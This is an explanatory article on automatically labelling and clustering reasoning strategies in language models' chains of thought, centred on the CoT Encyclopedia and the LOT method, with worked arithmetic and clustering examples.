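# Extracting reasoning strategies from chains of thought to predict and steer reasoning models

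## Reasoning traces and the strategies in them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. The training relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and earns a reward for correct answers, making similar text more likely in later attempts. A reasoning trace is the chain of thought from one attempt at a problem. A reader can recognise strategies in it, such as working backwards from the goal or checking a result by a second method. Researchers can now automatically sort the strategies in thousands of traces into categories, which they use to predict how a model will approach a new problem and to steer it towards a different approach.

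Traces are long. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The 20 traces on hard mathematics problems that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences.

A much shorter, invented trace can show what the strategies look like. The problem comes from Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Here the numbers are 3, 6, 8 and 10, and the target is 55.

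| Text of the trace | Strategy |
|---|---|
| I need 55 from 3, 6, 8 and 10, using each number once. | Restating the problem |
| 55 is 5 × 11, so I should look for a 5 and an 11. | Backward chaining |
| First the 5. 8 − 3 = 5. | Subgoal setting |
| That leaves 6 and 10, which make 16, 4 or 60, never 11. Multiplying won't work, so drop it. | Backtracking |
| But 60 is only 5 too many. 8 − 3 = 5, and 60 − 5 = 55. | Calculation |
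| Let me check. 10 × 6 = 60, 8 − 3 = 5, 60 − 5 = 55, and I used every number once. | Verification |

Grading only the final answer shows that this attempt succeeded but misses the false start and the recovery. Labels keep that information, and they let researchers compare how models work as well as how often they are right. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that exploring possible approaches took up 0.9% of the text from Qwen-2.5-32B, an ordinary model, and 14% of the text from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size and family.

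Labels may also help predict failures. In the same study, after exploring, models more often re-examined the problem or their progress in correct solutions, while in incorrect ones they tended to keep calculating or stop. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to correct habits linked to failure by telling models which strategy to follow.

### Getting hold of traces

The companies behind the best-known models do not release raw reasoning traces. OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's *Thinking* both state that customers can see at most a summary of the reasoning. The final answer is a poor substitute for the trace. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) classed 18.8% of the steps in traces as checking or judging, compared with 5.4% of the steps in the answers that followed. Most trace research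 therefore uses open models such as DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen family, and the smaller "distilled" models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Outsiders cannot check directly whether the findings apply to GPT or Claude.

A second advantage of open models is that anyone can run them and record their activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes each token. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for example, uses two distilled versions of R1. Some methods use small classifiers called probes to detect strategies in the activations, and others alter the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely.

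The problems usually come from public benchmarks with known answers, and a few names recur:

- GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.
- AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition with very hard problems and numerical answers. Researchers name it by year, as in AIME-24.
- MMLU-Redux is a corrected selection from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects.

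### Choosing a unit and a labeller

Researchers first have to decide how much of a trace each label covers. The coarsest choice is the whole trace, which Lee and colleagues mark as, for example, top-down or bottom-up. This suits habits that run through an entire attempt, but it doesn't record how often a behaviour occurs, so a trace with one check looks the same as a trace with thirty. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss by training a classifier to tell the traces of a very small Qwen3 model from those of a large one. Using counts by sentence, rather than a list of which behaviours occurred, raised accuracy by 3 to 14%.

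Bogdan and colleagues argue for using the sentence as the unit of analysis. They say a single token carries too little meaning and a paragraph is likely to mix several reasoning steps. Li, Fan and colleagues also label sentences, because a uniform unit makes it easy to add up results and compare models. They call this choice a trade-off and don't claim that sentences are the better unit in general.

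Zoumpoulidi and colleagues divide traces into steps rather than sentences, because one act of thinking can run over several sentences. A new step begins when the text starts serving a different purpose. These boundaries are hard to find. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's own line breaks do not reliably match units of thought. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a simple rule. A program cuts the trace at words such as "Therefore" and "However", then merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters. On GPQA questions, the cuts for one distilled model agreed 91.5% with those of GPT-5 Mini. This suggests that a simple rule can work well, at least on text that uses such words often to mark a new step.

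Researchers label hundreds of thousands of sentences with a judge model rather than by hand. A judge model is a language model that receives written definitions of the categories and returns a label for each piece of text. The right label can depend on context, so *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the full trace along with each segment. The same equation can be a new result, a remembered fact or a repetition. In the Countdown trace, for example, "8 − 3 = 5" appears three times and serves a different purpose each time.

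Several teams have measured how well judge models agree with people. Li, Fan and colleagues labelled 7,067 sentences by hand, tested four judge models on them and chose GPT-5, which matched the human label 86% of the time. Other teams report Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches due to chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.816 for a list of eight actions in programming tasks. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues report about 0.91 between their judge and each of two people, slightly above the 0.89 between the two people. Their comparison covers only the labels. The evidence for how they cut traces into steps, which is the more contestable part of a step-based method, is one author's inspection of 50 samples.

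### Categories fixed in advance

The most widely used list is also one of the shortest. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, look for four behaviours:

- Verification is the systematic checking of intermediate results, as in "Let's verify this result by...".
- Backtracking means explicitly dropping an approach after spotting an error ("This approach won't work because...").
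- Subgoal setting breaks a problem into manageable steps.
- Backward chaining starts from the desired outcome and works towards the givens. In Countdown this might mean noticing that a target of 75 calls for a number with a particular divisor.

They began by training two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at 30%. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the outputs and found that Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often than Llama even before training.

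To test whether the behaviours were the cause, the team fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen. Examples with the behaviours but wrong answers worked just as well, but examples with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at roughly its old level. This is good evidence that a few hand-picked labels can capture something that matters for learning, though the experiment used only one game and small models.

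The same experiment exposed a weakness of labelling text. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, in remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations until one fitted, without commenting on the failures. A judge that looks for explicit statements of verification would record a decline in checking, although the model was still in effect testing each combination against the target.

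Marjanović and colleagues built their list by reading R1's traces, and it describes stages rather than separate behaviours. A trace opens with a problem definition. The "bloom cycle" follows and is usually the longest stage. In it, the model breaks the problem down and reaches a first answer. The model then reconsiders that answer in one or more reconstruction cycles, which often start with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and the trace ends with a final decision. The researchers used GPT-4o to label 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task. Problem definitions were about the same length across tasks, and the tasks differed mainly in how much the model reconsidered.

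Much of R1's reconsidering repeated earlier work, which the team calls rumination. In one problem about seating eight people at a round table with three of them together, R1 found the correct answer, 720, early on. It then got 240 by another method, kept returning to the question, and had arrived at 480 by the twentieth cycle. A list of strategies drawn from one model may not fit another. Of two newer models the team examined, Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 did, but OpenAI's gpt-oss followed a very different pattern.

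Other lists come from research on people. Alan Schoenfeld studied recordings of students and mathematicians thinking aloud and divided their problem-solving into episodes such as reading, planning, exploring and verifying. Li, Fan and colleagues added a category for the moment a model commits to its answer, and applied the resulting eight categories to 410,991 sentences from 15 models.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues chose Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank kinds of thinking: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. It classifies some steps differently from Schoenfeld's scheme. For example, repeating a question word for word counts as remembering and paraphrasing it as understanding, while both count as reading in Schoenfeld's.

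Across seven reasoning models and three sets of mathematics problems, applying a procedure took up between 27% and 44% of steps, while creating, another of the six categories, stayed below 1%. The label "remembering" is misleading for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which devoted 28% of its steps to that category, more than double the share of most other models. When the team read some of the traces, they found the model repeatedly restating its intended answer and output format at the end, which has little to do with recalling knowledge.

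The team then tested whether the labels help distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, where guessing scores 0.5. Trace length alone gave an AUC of 0.613. Adding the share of each Bloom level and the transitions between levels raised it to 0.676, but classification accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%. The labels therefore add a little information about correctness beyond what length provides.

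### What a fixed list misses

The main objection to all these lists is that they include only the strategies somebody thought to look for. Gandhi and colleagues concede that they chose their four behaviours partly because these are easy to identify, and they name reasoning by analogy as one they left out. Chen and colleagues report that two text-only Qwen3 models sometimes set out to "visualize" a molecule in a chemistry question and did so by writing out its structural formula, a strategy that has no category in the standard lists.

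The alternative is to derive the categories from the traces. A judge model reads a sample and describes the strategies it finds in its own words. This produces many overlapping descriptions, which need merging. Lee and colleagues turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then use clustering to group nearby embeddings. *TRACES* (2026) takes a middle course, in which a model suggests names for the steps and the researchers merge them by hand into 13 or 14 types.

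Chen and colleagues tested the objection by comparing how well derived categories and Gandhi's four fixed behaviours could identify which of two Qwen3 models of different sizes had written a trace. The derived categories were 11.7% more accurate on average, but on MATH-500 the four behaviours did about as well in three of the five pairings. The four behaviours seem to fall furthest behind on problems outside the mathematics they were designed for.

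Defenders of fixed lists reply that results are hard to compare if every team derives its own categories. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, argue for a shared vocabulary and propose one with 28 elements from cognitive science. They applied it to 192,000 traces from 18 models and to 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud, a comparison that requires common categories. Yet their survey of 1,598 papers also supports the objection to fixed lists. Of those papers, 46% examined step-by-step organisation and only 9% examined backward chaining, which suggests that researchers gravitate towards what is easy to measure.

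In practice, results can be compared within one list of categories but not between lists. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that distilled models keep the reasoning profile of their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They found that carrying out a chosen method takes up 36% of tokens in both R1 and its distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues classified the reasoning steps of the same two models using Bloom's taxonomy. They found that "applying" accounts for 33% of steps in R1 and 44% in the distilled model, and conclude that distillation changed the style of thinking. Because the two teams used different problems, categories and units, the published figures are not enough to determine which of them is right.

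## How the CoT Encyclopedia turns traces into criteria

Lee and colleagues published the CoT Encyclopedia, their method for deriving categories from traces, at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In their preprint of May 2025, they divide the work into five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the traces and proposes criteria. A criterion is a dimension on which traces can differ, stated as two opposed strategies. "Analytical perspective", for example, sets top-down against bottom-up.
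2. An embedding model turns each criterion into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm groups criteria with similar embeddings, and one criterion from each group stands for the rest.
4. GPT-4o writes a rubric for each of these representatives, describing both sides.
5. GPT-4o uses the rubrics to place every trace on one side of every criterion.

Each criterion in the CoT Encyclopedia is a pair of opposites, and every trace gets exactly one of the two labels. This differs from the four behaviours of Gandhi and colleagues, since a trace can show all, some or none of them.

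### Proposing criteria

The procedure starts from n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a problem and yᵢ is a model's response to it. GPT-4o receives one response at a time, with instructions to name several meaningful criteria and give two contrasting patterns for each. The instructions include sample contrasts, such as "concrete" versus "abstract", and encourage GPT-4o to come up with its own. It returns a list with no explanations. Pooling the lists gives N raw criteria, c₁ to c_N, and each criterion cⱼ has two strategies, Aⱼ and Bⱼ.

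Lee and colleagues print the raw criteria for two traces. One trace answers a physics question about the speed of light in a block of glass that is moving towards an observer. The model used a formula for light in moving media, then reached the same result with the relativistic rule for adding velocities. GPT-4o proposed seven criteria for this trace, among them:

- Understanding Method (conceptual insight or formula application)
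- Validation Strategy (cross-verification or single-source verification)
- Problem Fragmentation (deconstruction or holistic approach)
- Exploratory Process (iterative consideration or direct pursuit)

GPT-4o proposed six criteria for the other trace, in which a model identifies an unknown compound from its spectra. One of them, Functional Group Identification (empirical or theory-driven), makes sense only in chemistry. Another, Problem Decomposition (stepwise breakdown or holistic assessment), is nearly the same as Problem Fragmentation in the physics list. Even these two traces show that some of the raw criteria are very specific and that many repeat each other in different words.

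### Embedding and grouping

To find the repeats, the team joins each criterion's name and its two strategies into one piece of text and embeds it:

eⱼ = E(cⱼ, Aⱼ, Bⱼ)

Here E is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and eⱼ is a list of d numbers. Stacking the lists gives a table with N rows and d columns. Including the strategies is sensible because a name can be ambiguous. For the chemistry trace, GPT-4o proposed a criterion called Verification Focus that contrasts two ways of using spectral data. The final set also has a criterion called Verification Focus, but it contrasts two entirely different strategies.

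The embedding captures only the wording of a criterion, not how the criterion would sort actual traces. Two criteria that split the traces in almost the same way can end up in different groups because GPT-4o phrased them differently.

The team measures how far apart two embeddings u and v are by cosine distance:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

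Hierarchical agglomerative clustering then groups the criteria. Each criterion starts in its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Merging can continue until one group is left, and stopping earlier leaves more, smaller groups. Once a group has several members, the algorithm also needs a rule for measuring its distance from other groups, such as the average over all pairs of members or the distance between the nearest pair. Lee and colleagues do not state which rule they used, and different rules can produce different groups.

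To decide where to stop, the team uses the silhouette score, which measures how well each item fits its group. For one item, let a be its average distance from the other members of its own group. Let b be its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. Then:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the item is much closer to its own group than to any other. A score near 0 puts it on the border between two groups, and a negative score means it would fit better in another group. An item alone in its group scores 0 by convention. Averaging over all items gives one score for each possible number of groups, and the number with the highest average is chosen.

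The CoT Encyclopedia then represents each group by its medoid, the criterion with the smallest total distance from the others in the group. The medoid is always a criterion GPT-4o wrote, so a person can read it, whereas a centroid is an average of the embeddings and usually doesn't correspond to any criterion.

### A worked example

Suppose GPT-4o has proposed four criteria for some Countdown traces, and each embedding has only two numbers. The criteria and vectors are invented.

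| Criterion | Side A | Side B | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| P. Starting point | From the target | From the given numbers | (1, 0) |
| Q. Direction of work | Backward | Forward | (0.96, 0.28) |
| R. Order of planning | Target first | Numbers first | (0.8, 0.6) |
| S. Final check | None | Recalculates the answer | (−0.6, 0.8) |

All four vectors have length 1, so the distance is simply 1 minus the product. For P and Q the product is 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96, which gives a distance of 0.04. The full set of distances is:

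| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Q | 0.04 | 0 | 0.064 | 1.352 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0 | 1.00 |
| S | 1.60 | 1.352 | 1.00 | 0 |

P and Q are closest, so they merge first. With the averaging rule, R is (0.20 + 0.064) / 2 = 0.132 from the new group and 1.00 from S, so R joins P and Q. That leaves two groups, {P, Q, R} and {S}.

Two groups give a higher average silhouette score than three, so the algorithm was right not to stop one merge earlier. With two groups, P has a = 0.12 and b = 1.60, which gives a score of 0.925. Q scores about 0.96, R scores 0.868, and S scores 0 because it is alone, for an average of 0.69. With three groups, P scores 0.8, Q scores only 0.375 because R is so close to it, and R and S, each alone, score 0, for an average of 0.29.

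The total distance to the other members of the large group is 0.24 for P, 0.104 for Q and 0.264 for R. Q has the smallest total, so it is the medoid. "Direction of work" therefore represents all three, while S represents only itself.

In the Countdown trace from the previous section, the model looked for factors of 55 and later checked how far 60 was from the target, so a judge would probably choose "backward", side A. The model also recalculated its answer at the end, which is side B of the other criterion. With 1 for side A and 0 for side B, the trace's row is (1, 0). The 0 stands for the opposite strategy, not a missing one.

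### Writing rubrics and labelling traces

A judge model could interpret a name such as "Direction of work" in many ways, so GPT-4o expands each medoid into a rubric. For each side of the criterion, it writes a definition of two or three sentences, three or four distinguishing characteristics and two short examples.

The template for this step has slots for the criterion's name and its two strategies, but not for traces or the other criteria in the group. GPT-4o therefore has to work out what the criterion means from a few words. This may explain some odd results with the Clarification Approach criterion. Its name suits a conversation in which one person can ask another what they mean, but a model working through a chemistry problem has nobody to ask. In the paper's example, GPT-4o labelled the chemistry trace "highly iterative" and cited its rhetorical questions, such as "Wait, but...", as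 follow-up questions.

In the last step GPT-4o reads one trace alongside one rubric. It quotes evidence for each side, notes any mixed signals and finishes with a verdict. If there are k rubrics, the label of trace i under rubric m is:

zᵢₘ = 1 if the trace matches side A, and 0 if it matches side B

The labels of n traces form a table Z with n rows and k columns, where each row is one trace's profile. GPT-4o also writes a prose report on each trace. Later analysis relies on the table rather than the reports because a program can count, compare and predict zeros and ones.

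### The six problem-solving criteria

For the main run, the team collected responses to GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 from three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B. Academic researchers made s1.1-32B by fine-tuning on a small set of R1's traces. All three models are built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, so the criteria come from a narrower range of models than if each had a different base.

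GPT-4o produced 4,057 raw criteria, which is surprisingly few. The three benchmarks have 3,698 questions in total, so three models would generate 11,094 responses. At six or seven criteria per response, as in the printed examples, there would be around 70,000 criteria. Perhaps GPT-4o processed only a sample of the responses, or the team removed exact repeats first. The preprint does not explain the difference.

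Lee and colleagues used the silhouette score to choose six groups, and the medoid of each group became a final criterion. For most criteria, the instructions they later use to steer models describe one side, and the other side is roughly the opposite.

| Criterion | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical Perspective | Top-down: start with the overall structure and break it into details | Bottom-up: start with details and build up |
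| Scope of Approach | Focused: concentrate on a few possibilities | Broad: survey many possibilities before narrowing down |
| Reasoning Type | Inductive: find a general rule in specific cases | Deductive: apply a general rule to the case |
| Idea Development | Sequential: pursue one line of thought at a time | Parallel: develop several lines side by side |
| Verification Focus | Data-driven: follow the evidence without a fixed guess | Hypothesis-driven: begin with a guess and test it |
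| Clarification Approach | Iterative: refine the understanding of the problem along the way | Immediate: settle it at the start |

Some of these labels are broader than their names suggest. For instance, the physics trace contains only two derivations from known formulas, with no measurements or other data. GPT-4o still called it "strongly evidence-driven", on the grounds that the model drew on physical principles and did not commit to an initial hypothesis.

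The criteria also overlap. In the team's instructions, top-down reasoning moves "from general principles to specific elements", which is close to the usual definition of deduction, and inductive reasoning builds general principles from specific observations, which resembles bottom-up reasoning. A trace's labels for Analytical Perspective and Reasoning Type may therefore give almost the same information. Clustering did not merge the two criteria, presumably because GPT-4o had worded them too differently.

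Traces also do not divide evenly between the two sides. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o labelled at most 7.6% of any model's responses "immediate", and only 1% of those from s1.1-32B. A criterion does little to distinguish traces when nearly all of them fall on the same side.

### How much depends on the representative

The medoid is one of several reasonable choices of representative, so Lee and colleagues tried three others: the most frequent criterion in each group, the one in the densest part of the group, and the one with the highest silhouette score. For five of the six groups, all the methods gave the same criterion.

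The exception was the group that Clarification Approach represents. Choosing the representative by silhouette score gave "computation style" instead, and choosing by density gave "clarity on steps". These three topics are quite different, so a judge that labels traces by computation style would presumably produce a different column of zeros and ones. The criteria in this group are probably only loosely related. This isn't visible in the final table, where the column for Clarification Approach looks like the other five.

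The agreement on the other five groups is reassuring, but the test is limited because it varied only the choice within each group and kept the raw criteria, the embeddings and the groups the same. The paper does not report results with a different embedding model, or with a model other than GPT-4o proposing the criteria. It also does not give the silhouette scores, so it is unclear how much better six groups scored than five or seven.

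### Different tasks, different criteria

The CoT Encyclopedia can produce a new list of criteria for each collection of responses, and Lee and colleagues count this among its main advantages. They ran it on two safety benchmarks. XSTest checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, and WildGuard covers harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and refusals. This time there were seven criteria:

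| Criterion | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance Strategy | Non-directive | Directive |
| Ethical Consideration | Technical response | Moral evaluation |
| Safety Precedence | Risk-engaging | Preventive |
| Idea Development | Sequential | Parallel |
| Content Handling | Open discussion | Censorship |
| Risk Assessment | High-risk awareness | Low-risk assumption |
| Content Intent | Malicious | Benevolent |

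Only Idea Development also appears among the six problem-solving criteria. Most of the others concern the model's attitude to the request or what it will discuss. They are useful for describing a response to a dangerous question, but they are not really reasoning strategies, such as working backwards or checking by a second method. The method does not distinguish these traits from reasoning strategies, so if the most obvious difference between responses is how cautious they are, GPT-4o can propose a criterion about caution.

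Another weakness of Content Intent is that GPT-4o judged at least 99% of each reasoning model's responses "benevolent" on both benchmarks. The criterion was among the final seven because many raw criteria resembled it, and the procedure does not test whether a criterion distinguishes between the traces it is meant to describe.

The team also clustered the criteria for individual benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 gave fairly similar criteria. Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended user requests that tests how well models follow instructions, gave noticeably different ones, including a new criterion, User Understanding. The team's explanation is that a maths problem mostly demands a correct solution, whereas an open-ended request also requires the model to work out what the user wants.

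To test whether the task or the model shapes the criteria, Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two Qwen models that are not reasoning models, one general and one specialised in mathematics. The new problem-solving criteria closely resembled the old ones, and problem-solving criteria still differed from safety criteria. They conclude that the benchmark influences the criteria more than the model does.

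The two sets of criteria are less similar than their names suggest. Five of the six problem-solving criteria kept their names, and Decision Strategy, which contrasts looking for the best solution with accepting a good enough one, replaced Clarification Approach. But Verification Focus changed its meaning. For the reasoning models it contrasts data with hypotheses, and for the two ordinary Qwen models it contrasts checking against principles with checking the numbers. The evidence from the safety benchmarks is harder to interpret, because the table of results for this test lists the reasoning models QwQ and s1.1, while the text refers to the ordinary Qwen models.

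The stability may also come partly from GPT-4o, which proposed the criteria in both runs. Contrasts such as top-down and bottom-up or inductive and deductive are common ways of describing reasoning, and GPT-4o may propose them for almost any solution to an academic problem. The experiment cannot rule this out. The team lists possible bias in GPT-4o's labels among the limitations. Having a second model propose criteria for the same traces would show how far this concern applies to the criteria too.

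The labels given under a criterion also vary greatly by benchmark. On Analytical Perspective, GPT-4o classed 76% of the R1 distilled model's GPQA-Diamond responses as bottom-up, but only 37% of its MATH-500 responses. The three reasoning models were within about seven percentage points of each other on any one benchmark. For this criterion at least, the benchmark is a much better predictor of the label than the model is.

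### What the procedure discards

Clustering reduces 4,057 criteria to six, so each final criterion stands for 676 on average. This removes repetition, as intended, but the physics trace shows that it also removes useful information. GPT-4o's raw list included Validation Strategy, which covers whether the model checked its result by a second method. The model did, and this is the kind of behaviour researchers want to find. The closest of the six final criteria is Verification Focus, which labels this trace "evidence-driven". That label could equally have applied if the model had used only one method.

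Rare strategies are the least likely to survive clustering. For example, Chen and colleagues found attempts to "visualize" a molecule in some traces. GPT-4o could easily turn this into a raw criterion such as "visual or symbolic representation". But if only a few traces showed it, the criterion would probably end up at the edge of a larger cluster, far from the medoid, and be left out of the final set. This weakens Lee and colleagues' case against fixed lists, since most of their six criteria are contrasts that a psychologist or philosopher could have written down without reading any traces. The raw criteria come closer to the variety Lee and colleagues were looking for.

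Putting each trace on one side also loses information. Long traces often mix strategies. The instructions for the last step tell GPT-4o to note mixed signals, but it must then pick the side that the trace "most closely matches". In the Countdown trace from the worked example, the model worked backward from 55, but it also listed what 6 and 10 could make, which is forward reasoning from the given numbers. Its label is 1 for "backward", the same as for a trace with no forward reasoning.

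The same rule applies when a criterion hardly fits. A model that solves an easy problem in two lines has no real opportunity to develop ideas in parallel, but its response still gets a label for Idea Development. GPT-4o can note in its written report that the choice was close or the evidence thin, but the table records only the label. Six criteria with two sides each allow only 64 profiles, and each of the 11,094 responses has to fit one of them.

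## Other ways to extract categories from text

The CoT Encyclopedia keeps a criterion when many raw criteria resemble it, even if it classifies nearly every trace the same way. Chen and colleagues instead require each category to help tell traces apart. Their method, the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT), takes traces from two models and builds a list of features that reveal which model wrote each trace. Other teams extract categories to find errors, cut traces short or count how many different solutions a model can produce.

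### How LOT builds its list

LOT borrows from qualitative research, in which people derive categories from their material instead of bringing them along. It has five steps:

1. A judge model reads two traces on the same question, one from each model, and lists the features that distinguish them. It knows which model wrote which trace.
2. The judge looks for these features in 40 more pairs, which turns each trace into a row of numbers.
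3. A logistic classifier learns to predict the source model from the numbers.
4. The classifier predicts the sources of further pairs. When it gets a pair wrong, the judge compares those two traces and adds the differences missing from the list. The procedure then returns to step 2.
5. Training ends when 20 rounds in a row leave the list unchanged, or when the procedure has used twice as many samples as the training set contains.

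The judge is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A model's name can reveal its size or speciality, so the team replaces it with a codename, such as "Omelet" for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of turning a trace into numbers. The first records whether each feature is present. The second records how often it occurs, which requires the judge to assign a feature to every sentence. Suppose the features are backtracking, verification and writing code. In the Countdown trace from the first section, two sentences abandon multiplication and two check the answer, so the trace becomes (1, 1, 0) by presence and (2, 2, 0) by frequency. A 0 means that the feature is absent, whereas in the CoT Encyclopedia it stands for the opposite strategy.

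For a trace with values x₁ to xₘ, the classifier computes:

P(model A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ))

Training sets the constant b and the weights w. Features with positive weights make model A more likely, and those with negative weights make model B more likely. Because each weight belongs to a named feature, a person can see which habits affect the prediction most.

When the list grows, the traces from earlier rounds have no values for the new features. LOT fills these gaps with zeros if the features record presence, and with estimates from similar traces if they record frequency. It does this only during training. For the published comparisons, the judge checks the test traces against the complete list.

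The list is less open than the name suggests. The instructions for adding features give examples, including the four behaviours described by Gandhi and colleagues and a series of stages from problem definition to solution verification, but also tell the judge to look beyond them. Verification appearing in a LOT list is therefore weak evidence that the judge would have found it without these examples.

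### Telling models apart

The team collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models. The problems came from GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500, AIME-24, AIME-25, and two sets of programming questions, CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, in which a model predicts what a piece of Python code will return. LOT correctly identified which of two models wrote a trace 80 to 100% of the time when the models differed substantially in size, base model or speciality, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 80 to 93% when distinguishing the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from the largest in the study, with 32 billion, and fell as the two models came closer in size.

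For the Qwen3 comparisons, the team tested three alternatives with the same judge:

- In few-shot prompting, the judge sees example traces from both models and predicts the source directly. LOT was 23.8 points more accurate on average.
- In Verbalized Machine Learning, the judge reads batches of traces and keeps revising a set of written rules. LOT was 19.6 points ahead.
- With the four fixed behaviours in place of LOT's features, the classifier was 11.7 points behind.

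Long traces limit how many examples the two prompting methods can use. In one comparison, AIME traces averaged 16,000 tokens, so three pairs of examples nearly filled the judge's context window. LOT needs to show the judge only one pair at a time.

The advantage over the four behaviours is harder to interpret, because counting contributes a lot of the accuracy whichever list is used. This is clearest for two closely related models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which its developers made from the former by further reinforcement learning:

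| Problems | Four behaviours, presence | LOT, presence | Four behaviours, frequency | LOT, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 58% | 58% | 87% | 90% |
| MATH-500 | 54% | 62% | 54% | 65% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66% | 86% | 89% | 95% |

On GPQA-Diamond, counting adds around 30 points to either list, while LOT's features add at most three. LOT's features matter more on the programming questions. Some of the gain from counting may reflect length, since a longer trace tends to contain more of every feature. None of the baselines uses length alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from it.

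The AIME results are the least certain. Only 15 questions were left for testing, so a single trace changes the accuracy by about three points.

### Habits that LOT found

One of the clearest differences was between Qwen3-8B and Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, a ByteDance model whose reasoning training used only programming data. On 20% of MATH-500 questions, Seed-Coder wrote a Python function and worked through what it would do. Qwen3-8B reasoned about code on only 2% of questions, all of which already contained code for drawing a diagram. For a question about the divisors of 284, Seed-Coder outlined the search in pseudocode and then wrote the program, while Qwen3-8B just did the calculation. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning habits from specialised training tend to persist on other kinds of problem. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

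Models can also differ in approach without differing in accuracy. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both answered about 98% of the LiveCodeBench questions correctly. Qwen3-14B spent more steps running the code on example inputs, and QwQ-32B spent more on working out how each input affects the result.

The best argument for deriving categories from text comes from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. On CRUXEval, it repeatedly checked that its answer was in the required format, far more than AceReason, which had similar accuracy. The team attributes this to training that rewards an answer only if a program can extract it. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues had found much the same habit in the related model Phi-4-reasoning but gave it the misleading label "remembering", whereas LOT gave it its own name.

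Within the Qwen3 family, the largest model more reliably recalled relevant knowledge and checked whether a method suited the problem. Smaller ones tended to evaluate the same information again and again, or to switch between theories without settling on one. To see which habits go with correct answers, the team calculated an odds ratio for each feature:

odds ratio = (correct ÷ wrong, among traces with the feature) / (correct ÷ wrong, among traces without it)

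On GPQA-Diamond, the odds that Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly were 2.78 times as high when it checked a solution against the answer options. This odds ratio was above 1 for most habits of the largest model, but for "visualizing" molecules it was 0.43, even for Qwen3-32B itself. Chen and colleagues point out that complex structures are hard to write in plain text. Another possible explanation is that the model writes out structures mainly when a question is difficult. Odds ratios can't separate these explanations. The team then rewrote traces to test whether the habits affect the answers.

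### What LOT can miss

LOT produces a list of differences between two models, not a description of how either one reasons. Training can stop once the classifier works. If Seed-Coder had written Python in every trace, that feature alone would have identified it, and training could have ended before the judge found any others. A habit that both models share equally would not help the classifier.

The lists are at least fairly repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran LOT five times on the same two models, with a different random seed each time, and got 93 features in total. These clustered into 17 themes, 11 of which appeared in at least four runs. All five runs used Llama as the judge, so the test gives little evidence of what another judge would find.

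*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) shows that categories can identify a model without being selected for that purpose. The method finds recurring "operators" in traces without labels, and three judge models assigned new samples to the right operator 70 to 76% of the time. Features based on the operators, together with characteristic phrases, identified the source model with an average AUC of 0.987. The phrases make this result difficult to compare with LOT's, because wording can identify a model even when its strategy is the same as another's.

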